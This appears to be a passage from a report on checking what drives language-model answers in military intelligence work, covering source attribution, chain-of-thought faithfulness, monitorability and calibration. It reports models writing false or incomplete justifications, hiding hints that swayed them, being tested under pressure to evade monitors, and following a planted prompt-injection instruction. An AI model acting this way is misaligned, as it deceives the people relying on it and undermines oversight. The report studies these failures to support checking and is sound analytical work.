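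effect of R2 = p(answer | all reports) − p(answer | all reports except R2)

In an invented example, the answer that the unit has left Site K has a probability of 0.90 with all three reports in the prompt, 0.85 without R2, and 0.30 without R2 and R3. R3 repeats R2, so either report is enough for the answer. Removing R2 alone therefore lowers the probability by only 0.05, which makes it seem that the model hardly used R2. Removing both reports lowers it by 0.60, which shows their joint effect. The remaining 0.30 must come from elsewhere, perhaps from a pattern in the training data that mobile launchers rarely stay in one place for long.

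An enemy could exploit this weakness. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that contains a genuine article with a release date and a planted instruction to output the same date. Removing only one of them barely changes the answer, because the other still supplies the date, so the test does not expose the instruction.

Long documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that 19.5% of the questions in one test set asked about a fact that also appeared outside the passage marked as its source. The share was about half for financial reports, which, like staff reports, repeat figures in summaries and tables. They then tested four models with either the marked passage or every known copy of the fact masked. Depending on the model, 41–56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the marked passage was masked but became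 wrong when every known copy was masked. These percentages are rough because each is based on only 25 to 32 questions.

Some answers stayed the same even when the researchers masked every known copy, including 53% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers. In these cases, the model may have answered from memory, guessed, or used a copy the researchers had missed.

Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of removals can show which of two copies the model used. At Site K this hardly matters, because R2 and R3 have the same origin. The useful test is to remove all reports from one origin together. Software can find many copies automatically, and in the experiment this closed 78% of the gap between masking one passage and masking all known copies. But matching content does not prove a common origin, so the system also needs a record of where each report came from.

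### Sharing the credit among reports

One way to handle duplicates is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It measures how much a report adds to every possible set of the other reports, and averages the results:

φ(R) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {R}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of other reports, and |S| is the number of reports in S. The total number of reports is n, and v(S) is the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only S. To keep the example short, we keep R1, the imagery report, in the prompt throughout, so n is 2. We also assume that removing R3 alone also leaves a probability of 0.85. R2 then adds 0.55 if R3 is absent and 0.05 if R3 is present, so its value is the average, 0.30. R3 gets the same value, and the two add up to the full 0.60.

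This reveals the joint effect, but an officer who sees two reports with equal scores may again assume they come from two sources. If there were four rewordings of one report, each would get only a quarter of the credit, and an independent report could look more important than the source behind all four.

The exact calculation needs one run for every possible set of reports, so three reports need 8 runs and 20 need over a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) limits the runs to ten per document and estimates the rest. The paper states that its estimate assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

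### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fit a simple model to the results of a few dozen random removals. ContextCite divides the documents into sources, usually sentences. For each run, it keeps or removes each source with equal probability and computes the probability p of the original answer. It converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), the logit, because a straight line can fit logits better than probabilities, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. It then fits

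logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if source i is in the prompt and 0 if not, and d is the number of sources. The weight wᵢ is the score of source i. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it explains why 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

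Random removals partly solve the problem of duplicates, because R3 is missing in about half of the runs, and in those runs the presence of R2 makes a large difference. For the Site K figures, a linear fit without the LASSO penalty gives R2 and R3 the same large weight, but its predictions are still inaccurate.

| Reports in the prompt | Invented probability | Prediction of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
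| R1, R2, R3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| R1, R2 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| R1, R3 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| R1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The line assumes that each report adds a fixed amount regardless of what else is in the prompt, which is false for duplicate reports. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their method may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few removals out when fitting the line, then checking whether it predicts their effects. This check would reveal the poor fit here.

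ContextCite has other limitations. If an answer states that the unit has left and then that the route past Site K is clear, the second statement may get no source because it follows from the first. A document that supports a statement can also get a low score if the model already had the fact in memory. The method should work this way, though it may surprise users. For the missile range, the officer could take the low score as a warning that the model did not need the manual.

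In tests on small models from 2024, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including measures of how similar a source is to the answer. It also ranked planted instructions as the most influential source over 95% of the time. ContextCite needs 32 extra runs of the model per answer, though these can run in parallel and the same 32 cover every statement in the answer. That much computation would be acceptable for one question about an air defence battalion but probably not for every query on a portal with over a million users.

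### Cheaper and finer methods

A successor, AT2, avoids most of this computation. Language models compute attention weights, numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. Simply averaging these weights does not reliably show what influenced an answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore used removals on 2,000 training examples to learn which parts of the attention mechanism to rely on. This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but afterwards AT2 can score an answer in less than half the time one run takes, with about the same quality as ContextCite. AT2 needs access to the model's internals, and an armed force would probably have to repeat the training after each model update.

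For long files, Wang and colleagues divide the texts into groups, keep the groups with the most influence on the answer and split them again until single texts remain. On one set of questions, their method found 89% of the malicious texts planted by a known attack. *TokenShapley* (2025) assigns credit to single tokens, which would help an officer see which number in a table led to a number in the answer. It reports accuracy gains of 11–23% on two test sets.

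ContextCite does not need access to a model's internals, but it does need the probability that the model gives a particular answer, which a chat window does not show. An agency that controls which documents go into the prompt can estimate that probability by asking the same question repeatedly, with and without the documents, and counting how often the answer appears. About ten runs with the documents and ten without are usually enough to distinguish a probability of 0.90 from one of 0.30, but distinguishing 0.90 from 0.85 would take nearly 700 of each.

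### Tracing an answer to training data

If an answer survives the removal of every relevant document, the next question is where in the training data it came from. The most direct test would be to train the model again without a particular document and see whether the answer changes. This is far too expensive to do for each document, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

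f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, θ₋ᵢ for the parameters it would have had without document i, and N for the number of training documents. The function f measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of the answer "120 km". The loss ℓᵢ measures how badly the model predicts document i. The gradients, marked ∇, show how f and ℓᵢ change when the parameters change slightly. The matrix H describes the curvature of the average loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes.

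Roughly, the formula measures whether the adjustments that helped the model predict document i also made the answer more likely. If they did, the result is negative, because removing the document would make the answer less likely. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that the mathematics behind the estimate assumes a kind of loss that neural networks do not have, so for them the formula approximates a related quantity instead of the effect of full retraining. A high score can also be misleading because, according to *Under the Influence* (2026), a training text may score highly by sharing some incidental feature with the question. For the question about the missile's range, this could be an article on a different missile with a similar table.

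*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that people acting in bad faith could pick the method that suits their claim. A vendor could do this to deny using a particular source.

Researchers can test these tracing methods on facts whose origin they know. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark that trains a model further on a set of abstracts, then selects the facts that the model gets right only after that training. The tracing method must find the abstracts that contain those facts. An agency that trained an open model on its own manuals could test a tracing tool the same way.

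OLMoTrace, by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), searches trillions of tokens of training text. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it looks for the longest word-for-word matches with the model's output and ranks the documents that contain them. The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text.

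A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they led to the answer. Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. In tests on program code, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on longer passages after the researchers renamed variables. A model that paraphrased a manual would cause the same problem. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgments and found 86% of the matching text in its intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decisions. An officer most wants to trace short conclusions such as "the unit has left", but these contain little text to match.

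Ordinary customers can't use either method. Influence functions require the model's weights and training data, and text matching requires a searchable copy of that data. Vendors of commercial models usually release neither the weights nor the data. OLMoTrace works for the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, can search the data it trained them on. An armed force could demand such access in a contract or use an open model, but these methods would still explain only what the model drew from its training. R1, R2 and R3 are in the prompt, so removal tests are the right way to check whether the model used them.

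### Whether support is enough

Many developers and buyers measure only whether the cited source supports the claim, and there is a good argument for this. The watch officer wants to know whether the battalion has left. If R2 reports the departure, the officer can judge the claim from the report's date and the doubt about its source. The battalion's location is the same whether the model used R2 or guessed and found R2 afterwards. People also often remember a fact first and then look up a reference for it.

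The US sourcing rules seem compatible with this view. ICD 206 requires an endnote for each source on which a judgment depends. If an analyst reads R2 and bases the judgment on it, the published analysis depends on R2, whether or not the model used R2.

Wallat and colleagues object that in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex, it is hard to check whether a source supports a claim, and that an unfaithful citation can create unwarranted trust in an answer. This danger is real, but it is mainly a reason to check support better. If a reader misunderstands a long legal document, knowing that the model relied on it will not correct the misunderstanding.

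The stronger reason to care about faithfulness is that it helps predict whether the next answer will be supported. The officer who checked the missile range found that the manual supported 120 km. That check did not show what the model would answer once the manual changed, and an officer who had seen ten supported answers in a row might reasonably have stopped checking. Similarly, if an officer opens only three of the 20 citations in a brief, how likely the other 17 are to support their statements depends partly on whether the model took its statements from the documents or happened to agree with them.

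Faithfulness also matters when a source turns out to be wrong. If the partner service withdraws R2, a headquarters needs to find every answer that R2 influenced, including those that do not cite it. Support checks would find only statements that R2 supports, but a removal test could also find an unsupported statement that the model based on a misreading of R2.

An agency can test the system before it goes into use and after each update, rather than testing every answer. It can use a simpler method that follows from another condition Wallat and colleagues propose but did not test. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, a model that relied on the document should change its answer or stop citing the document for the old answer. Testers could change the range in a copy of the manual from 120 km to 150 km, ask the question again, and repeat this for a few hundred facts. They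 would need control over the files, but not access to the model's weights or training data. For facts that the model often answers from memory, the agency could have the system quote the current document directly.

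## Explanations of how the model reached its answer

Removing the partner report (R2) from the prompt can show that the model relied on it, but not why the model gave it more weight than the imagery (R1). A watch officer who has to act on the Site K answer may want to know why. Explanation faithfulness refers to whether a stated reason was a real cause of the model's answer. A stated reason can be sensible, and even point to the right conclusion, without having helped produce the answer.

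### Rationales, chains of thought and internal analyses

A rationale is a justification that the model writes after its answer. If the officer asks why the model answered that the unit has left, the software feeds the original question, the answer and the new question back into the model, which generates the rationale as a continuation of that text. The rationale cannot have caused the answer, because the answer came first. It may still describe the cause correctly, but nothing in the procedure checks this.

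A chain of thought is text that the model writes before its answer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a reasoning model writes a series of steps to a scratch pad. The software feeds this text back through the model to produce the next steps until it produces the answer. These steps can influence the answer, which makes them better evidence than a rationale. But the question and the documents are still in the prompt, so the model can also reach its answer in a way that does not appear in the steps. Some products show users only a summary of this text, which is less direct evidence of the computation.

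In an internal analysis, researchers examine the numbers that the model computes between input and output and try to work out which of them led to the answer. They do not use the model's own account. This work requires specialists and access to the model's parameters, so an operator would normally see only the results of the analysis.

### What a faithful explanation needs

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step has to matter, so a step fails if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. The answer has to depend on the steps rather than on something else. The explanation has to include every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. The steps should also be logically sound. This last condition fits badly with the others, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because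 a faithful explanation of bad reasoning would include its logical errors.

Suppose the officer mentions in the question that the colonel thinks the battalion has left. The model's explanation is that R2 is newer than R1 and reports a departure. Both statements are true. But if the model would have given a different answer without the remark about the colonel, the explanation omits a critical cause, and the officer cannot detect the omission from reading it.

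Many researchers overlook the problem. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and had GPT-4o classify how each one used them. About 22% relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation, for instance to diagnose errors or to argue that a system was safe. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did so. These figures are approximate because a model did the classification, but military buyers should expect to find the same assumption in vendors' documents.

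### Tests with inserted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation omits a cause of its answer by adding that cause themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions in which the right option always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter on a new question where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models wrote detailed reasons for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

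Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often newer models' chains of thought omit a hint that changed their answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They asked questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, they rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports.

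Non-reasoning models are probably worse than reasoning models at explaining what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested seven kinds of cue and found that three reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o did.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. One hint cited a Stanford professor's opinion, another claimed that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and a third presented the answer as stolen from the answer key. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did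 not acknowledge hints consistently more often.

The apparent progress is uncertain because the figures are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges used different criteria. The choice of judge greatly affects the score. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a procedure that first searched for telltale phrases counted 97% of the chains as faithful, while a language model that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint counted 54%. A chain of thought that reads "The colonel believes the unit has left, and the reports agree" would pass the phrase search, even though it mentions the colonel without revealing that his opinion determined the answer.

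The professor's opinion and the supposed earlier answer had the lowest rates of acknowledgment, at 54% and 36%. These two hints are also the closest to everyday staff work, where the equivalents would be a superior's view and yesterday's briefing. On average, the hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. An officer can avoid much of this influence by leaving other people's opinions out of the prompt.

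### What the reader of the answer misses

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young also compared the chain of thought with the answer the user sees. He searched both for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had followed the hint.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
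| Neither | 11.8% |

About two thirds of the answers gave no sign of the hint. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but none of the answers did. The method is crude because it counts words such as "expert" and "source", which can appear for other reasons and are more likely to appear in a long text. But the gap is large enough that a buyer should ask whether operators can open the full chain of thought.

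Few operators will regularly read the chain of thought. In Young's first study, its typical length ranged from about 800 tokens to 3,800 (nearly 3,000 words), depending on the model. A watch officer has no time to read that much for every question, but an investigator or an analyst preparing a product for others does.

Hint tests also exaggerate how often a model's written steps are unfaithful to its reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint, because the hint may work through the written steps. If the colonel's opinion makes the model examine R2 first, and the steps about R2 then produce the answer, those steps are real causes of the answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were judged faithful by other measures. The models were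 small and the questions simple, but the argument is sound. It is of little help to the watch officer, though, because an explanation that omits the colonel's influence still makes the conclusion look more independent than it is.

### Whether the written steps carry the answer

Another kind of test changes the reasoning steps instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' chains of thought or reworded the chains, then checked whether the answer changed. The models sometimes relied heavily on their written reasoning and sometimes mostly ignored it. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

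In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that much of this variation depends on how hard the task is for the model. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases for school mathematics, where the model's normal accuracy was 87%. The share was 22% for general knowledge questions and 41% for a set of harder reasoning tasks, where its normal accuracy was 58%. The type of error explains little of this difference, since the same kind of numerical error made 65% of answers to difficult arithmetic problems wrong.

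On the easy questions, the model usually continued as if the error were not there. The steps on the screen then had little effect on the answer, and an operator who checked them would learn little about where it came from. The model's original, correct steps may still have been useful, because the model may have detected the error and recalculated from the question. A model trained specifically for reasoning carried fewer errors through to the answer, which is what a user would want. All three models were small, so the percentages will not apply to the systems on GenAI.mil.

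The pattern still suggests where an officer should focus when checking an answer. "Has the unit left Site K?" is an easy question once R2 is in the prompt, so the officer should check R2 rather than the model's reasoning. Calculating distances, fuel and arrival times for 40 vehicles is hard, and the model's steps are worth reading because a wrong distance in the third step may well make the later steps wrong.

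### Newer models reveal less

The *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published on 3 September 2026, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI has relied partly on chains of thought for this, but found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain information that would reveal a problem. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

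These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI put Astra under pressure to evade its monitors, and in the company's other tests Astra behaved better overall than Sol. A chain of thought without warning signs was never proof that nothing was wrong. For someone who reads explanations, the findings mean only that it is weaker evidence from Astra than it was from Sol. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT Mil, so the trend matters to the armed forces even where they still use older models.

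Part of Astra's reasoning may not appear as text. Kahn describes a design called recurrent depth, in which the model passes its internal values through the same layers several times without producing text. Studies have found that this design can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that the company had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the reasoning legible. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes.

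In November, a team of OpenAI researchers reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) that better basic training and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and training on text from other models can make it easier for a model to control its chain of thought. The team calls its two measures imperfect, but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

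Reading a model's reasoning can even make a check less accurate. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model reviewed records of another's actions and missed 19% of the violations. When it also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, and that other researchers found cases where the reasoning helped. The reviewer was a model, so the effect on people may differ. But an officer can easily read R1, R2 and R3 before the model's reasoning, and is then less exposed to a persuasive account of them.

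The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own answer. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning text had become less informative through other training, and it also benefited ordinary models. However, a reader may be able to predict the answer from a text that still leaves out a cause. For example, a reader could predict the answer perfectly from "R2 is the newest report, so the unit has left", although it does not mention the colonel.

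Chains of thought are still worth keeping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading them was one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

### Circuit tracing and attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following a computation inside a model. It breaks the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number close to 60. It then draws an attribution graph for one prompt, in which each active feature is a point and an arrow between two features shows how strongly one contributes to the other. Researchers group and name the features, then check the result by suppressing a feature to see whether the output changes.

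Barez and colleagues recount what researchers found when they used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features worked like entries in a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Others calculated the sum more exactly, and the two kinds together produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the procedure taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That procedure is a correct way to add, but the reply left out the lookup features.

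That omission is harmless. In another example, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from 4 and chosen 0.8 because it would lead to that answer. A planner who asks whether the fuel will last for 300 km, and adds that the commander thinks it will, could likewise receive a calculation worked backwards from the commander's view.

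An attribution graph can expose a convincing but false explanation, but it cannot do so for routine work. Jia and Mu describe circuit tracing as labour-intensive, hard to scale and limited to individual examples. Each new question needs its own graph, which people have to interpret. A prompt asking for the sum of 36 and 59 is only a handful of tokens long, whereas one with retrieved passages can run to thousands. The graph is also incomplete, because its features come from a simplified replacement for parts of the model and miss whatever that replacement does not reproduce.

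Later work tries to automate the reading. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a system that translates the activity in the model's successive layers into words for each token of the chain of thought. A second program learns which patterns accompany unfaithful reasoning. In the Site K case, such a tool might show "left" in the inner layers before the written steps discussed any report, which would suggest that the model had reached its answer early.

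A detector like this learns from examples labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so it is only as good as those labels. Jia and Mu trained a similar program to predict from a model's internal values how the model would handle a planted error. It was right 99.9% of the time with labels from a simple rule, and 75.0% with more careful labels for the same cases. The higher score came mostly from a flaw in the rule. They also found that altering the model along the directions the program had identified mostly failed to change the model's behaviour, so a signal that predicts behaviour does not necessarily cause it. Only the vendor can run such tools on a commercial model.

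### Making the procedure visible

A designer can also prescribe the procedure that produces a recommendation, rather than look for the cause of an answer. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, put fixed analytical methods on top of a language model. The model fills in parts of a form, and ordinary software does the rest. They call the line between the software and the model the "explainability barrier". Anyone can check each operation above this line, but the model below it remains opaque.

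One of their methods, question-option-criteria, closely resembles the decision matrix that military staffs use to compare courses of action. The staff states the question, lists the options, chooses criteria and gives each criterion a weight. The model scores every option on every criterion. The software then computes

total(option) = Σ weight(criterion) × score(option, criterion)

Suppose a staff has to route a transport aircraft in the region of Site K, and the model gives these scores, made up for this example, from 1 (bad) to 5 (good).

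| Option | Safety (weight 0.5) | Arrival time (weight 0.3) | Fuel (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly past Site K | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Fly around it | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Wait for new imagery | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.1 |

The direct route has the highest total, but the staff can test this result by changing one score. If the direct route's safety score is 2 instead of 4, its total drops to 3.5 and it comes last. It stays ahead of waiting only if its safety score is above 3.2. The recommendation therefore depends on the claim that the battalion has left, which depends on R2. The staff can discover this without a faithful account of the model's computation.

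The table also shows a questionable rule, a weighted sum that lets short flying time and low fuel use make up for the danger of losing the aircraft. A commander who sees the weights can object and demand a minimum safety score. The trade-off would be much harder to notice if the same recommendation were written in fluent prose.

The table does not explain the score of 4. That score came from below the barrier, and the model may have chosen it to suit a conclusion it had already reached, as it did with the cosine. Jansen and Pehlke have several copies of a model score the options from the viewpoints of different stakeholders, then look for outliers. This helps with differences of judgment but not with an error in a report that every copy reads. It would be better to have people set the weights before they see any scores, and to require a report number beside each score. Jansen and Pehlke report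 that their system reproduced human decision logic on investment decisions and logistics data, among other cases. This is evidence that the system's results are reasonable, but not that its stated reasons produced them.

An argument map suits questions of fact better than a matrix. It is a diagram with the conclusion at the top and the reasons for and against below it, each connected to what it supports or attacks. For Site K, R2 would go directly under "the unit has left". The press article (R3) would go under R2, because it repeats R2, and R1 would go on the opposing side with a note that it is two days older. The officer could see at a glance that the conclusion depends on a single report. A model can draft such a map, but it may place R3 beside R2 as a second reason, so someone has to check the connections.

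Lists of assumptions and rejected alternatives serve the same purpose, and analysts are already expected to provide both under ICD 203. One alternative might be that only some of the launchers left. However, a model that has already given its answer can easily produce weak alternatives and dismiss them. A separate session in which the model has to make the best case that the battalion is still there would test that alternative more fairly.

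None of these formats shows what caused the answer, and vendors should not suggest otherwise. Their advantage is that an officer can check a date, a weight or a missing report against the file, which is not possible with a claim about the model's internal reasons.

### Whether human staff do any better

Officers also give unreliable reasons for their decisions. Perry (2026), a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, raises this objection in *Trust but Verify*, a study of language models for military decisions. A company commander may swear that terrain and doctrine determined a manoeuvre when fatigue and fear did. Perry cites decades of psychological research for the view that much human reasoning is rationalisation after the fact. Nobody asks officers which neurons fired before they gave an order, so he sees no reason to demand the equivalent from a machine. He adds that explanations take time,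 and that delay can be fatal in combat.

The objection is a good reason not to ban a model until its internal workings are fully understood, since no headquarters could meet that standard for its people either. But it does not show that a model's stated reasons deserve as much weight as an officer's. A commander knows how the service trained an intelligence officer, has often seen whether the officer's earlier assessments were right, and can ask follow-up questions. The officer is also accountable for careless assessments. The commander can therefore use the officer's advice even if the officer's account of his own thinking is partly wrong.

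Perry largely agrees that trust should rest on performance, and suggests treating models like junior lieutenants who have to earn it. But under the Department of War's 30-day target, a newer model may have replaced the one with the good record by the next month, whereas a lieutenant is still the same person. A model can also repeat the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, while a lieutenant's mistakes stay mostly within one unit.

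Accountability is even harder to transfer. Perry would hold a model's creators responsible until there is a clear policy. ICD 505 instead holds intelligence agency staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI. This works only if staff can check the grounds for an answer themselves, which at Site K means opening R1 and R2.

Perry wants transparency to be fullest after the event, and compares it to a crashed jet's flight recorder. The comparison fits the prompt, the retrieved documents and the model version, which software can save exactly. A saved chain of thought is more like the pilot's own account of the flight, which investigators would want but would check against the recorder's data.

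## How confidence and conflicting evidence are expressed

A commander routing an aircraft past Site K will ask how likely it is that the air defence battalion has left. The imagery (R1) shows launchers on 3 March and the partner report (R2) reports a departure by 5 March, which does not answer the question directly. US intelligence analysts have a fixed vocabulary for such judgments. A language model can easily use the same words, but they help the commander only if they match how often the model is right.

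### The probability words in ICD 203

ICD 203 requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to choose from one of two sets of terms.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
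| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

A product that mixes terms from the two sets needs a disclaimer. The scale has no term for complete certainty, and it leaves out "possible" and "may", which fit almost any probability. Neighbouring bands share their end points, so an 80% chance can be "likely" or "very likely".

Likelihood describes the event, while ODNI uses "confidence" for the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Anyone can say with high confidence that a tested coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An officer with no reports on the battalion might also put the chance that it has left at 50%, but with low confidence. The distinction matters to a commander who is deciding whether to wait, because one new image could move the officer's estimate to 5% or 95%.

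Senior readers have found the two ideas confusing when they appeared in one sentence, according to a National Intelligence University (NIU) paper. In all the guidance the paper compared on setting confidence levels, the quality of the sourcing carried the most weight. Some of the guidance also included the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception.

AI researchers use "confidence" in yet another sense, to mean the probability that an answer is right. For a yes-or-no question, this is what ICD 203 calls likelihood. If a chatbot displays "The unit has left (confidence: 90%)", an analyst may think the figure means the sources are reliable, although it doesn't assess them. A tool for intelligence staff should label the number as a likelihood and describe the evidence separately.

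### Getting a number out of a model

Software can calculate a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the formula for an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Multiplying the probabilities of four tokens at 0.9 each gives 0.66. Longer answers get lower products simply because of their length, so researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which brings the result back to 0.9. Differences in wording are harder to correct for, because "the unit has left" and "the battalion has moved out" mean the same but split the probability between them. A model that always reports a departure can therefore still appear unsure. The training that makes a model helpful in conversation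 also tends to make these probabilities less accurate.

A simpler method, which works in any chat window, is to ask the model how sure it is. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that, for models trained on human feedback, this stated confidence can be more reliable than their token probabilities. But the stated confidence is generated text, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that it changes with the wording of the request.

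The third method asks the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. Kuhn and colleagues introduced a version called semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to hallucinations in 2024. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, describe how it groups answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one claim count together. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

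H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

If a model answers the same question ten times, and eight answers report that the battalion has left while two report that it is still there, the entropy of the answers (H) is 0.72 bits. H would be 1 for an even split and 0 if all ten agreed. A high value is a good reason to distrust an answer, but repeated runs take a lot of time and computing power.

Low entropy is less informative. If the search returns R2 and the press article that repeats it (R3) every time, all ten answers will probably report a departure and the entropy will be zero. The model is then consistent, but the evidence is as weak as before. The other two methods have the same limitation.

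### Expected calibration error

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is their average stated confidence.

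Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 at 60%, of which 30 are right. The first bin has an accuracy of 70% and a gap of 0.20. The second has no gap. The error is therefore

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10

All of this error is in the answers an officer is most likely to accept without checking. The officer would expect five of the 50 answers given at 90% confidence to be wrong, but 15 are.

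A low ECE is not enough to make confidence useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. In the example, the model would give all 100 answers a confidence of 65%. An officer with time to check only 20 of them could not use these scores to decide which ones to check.

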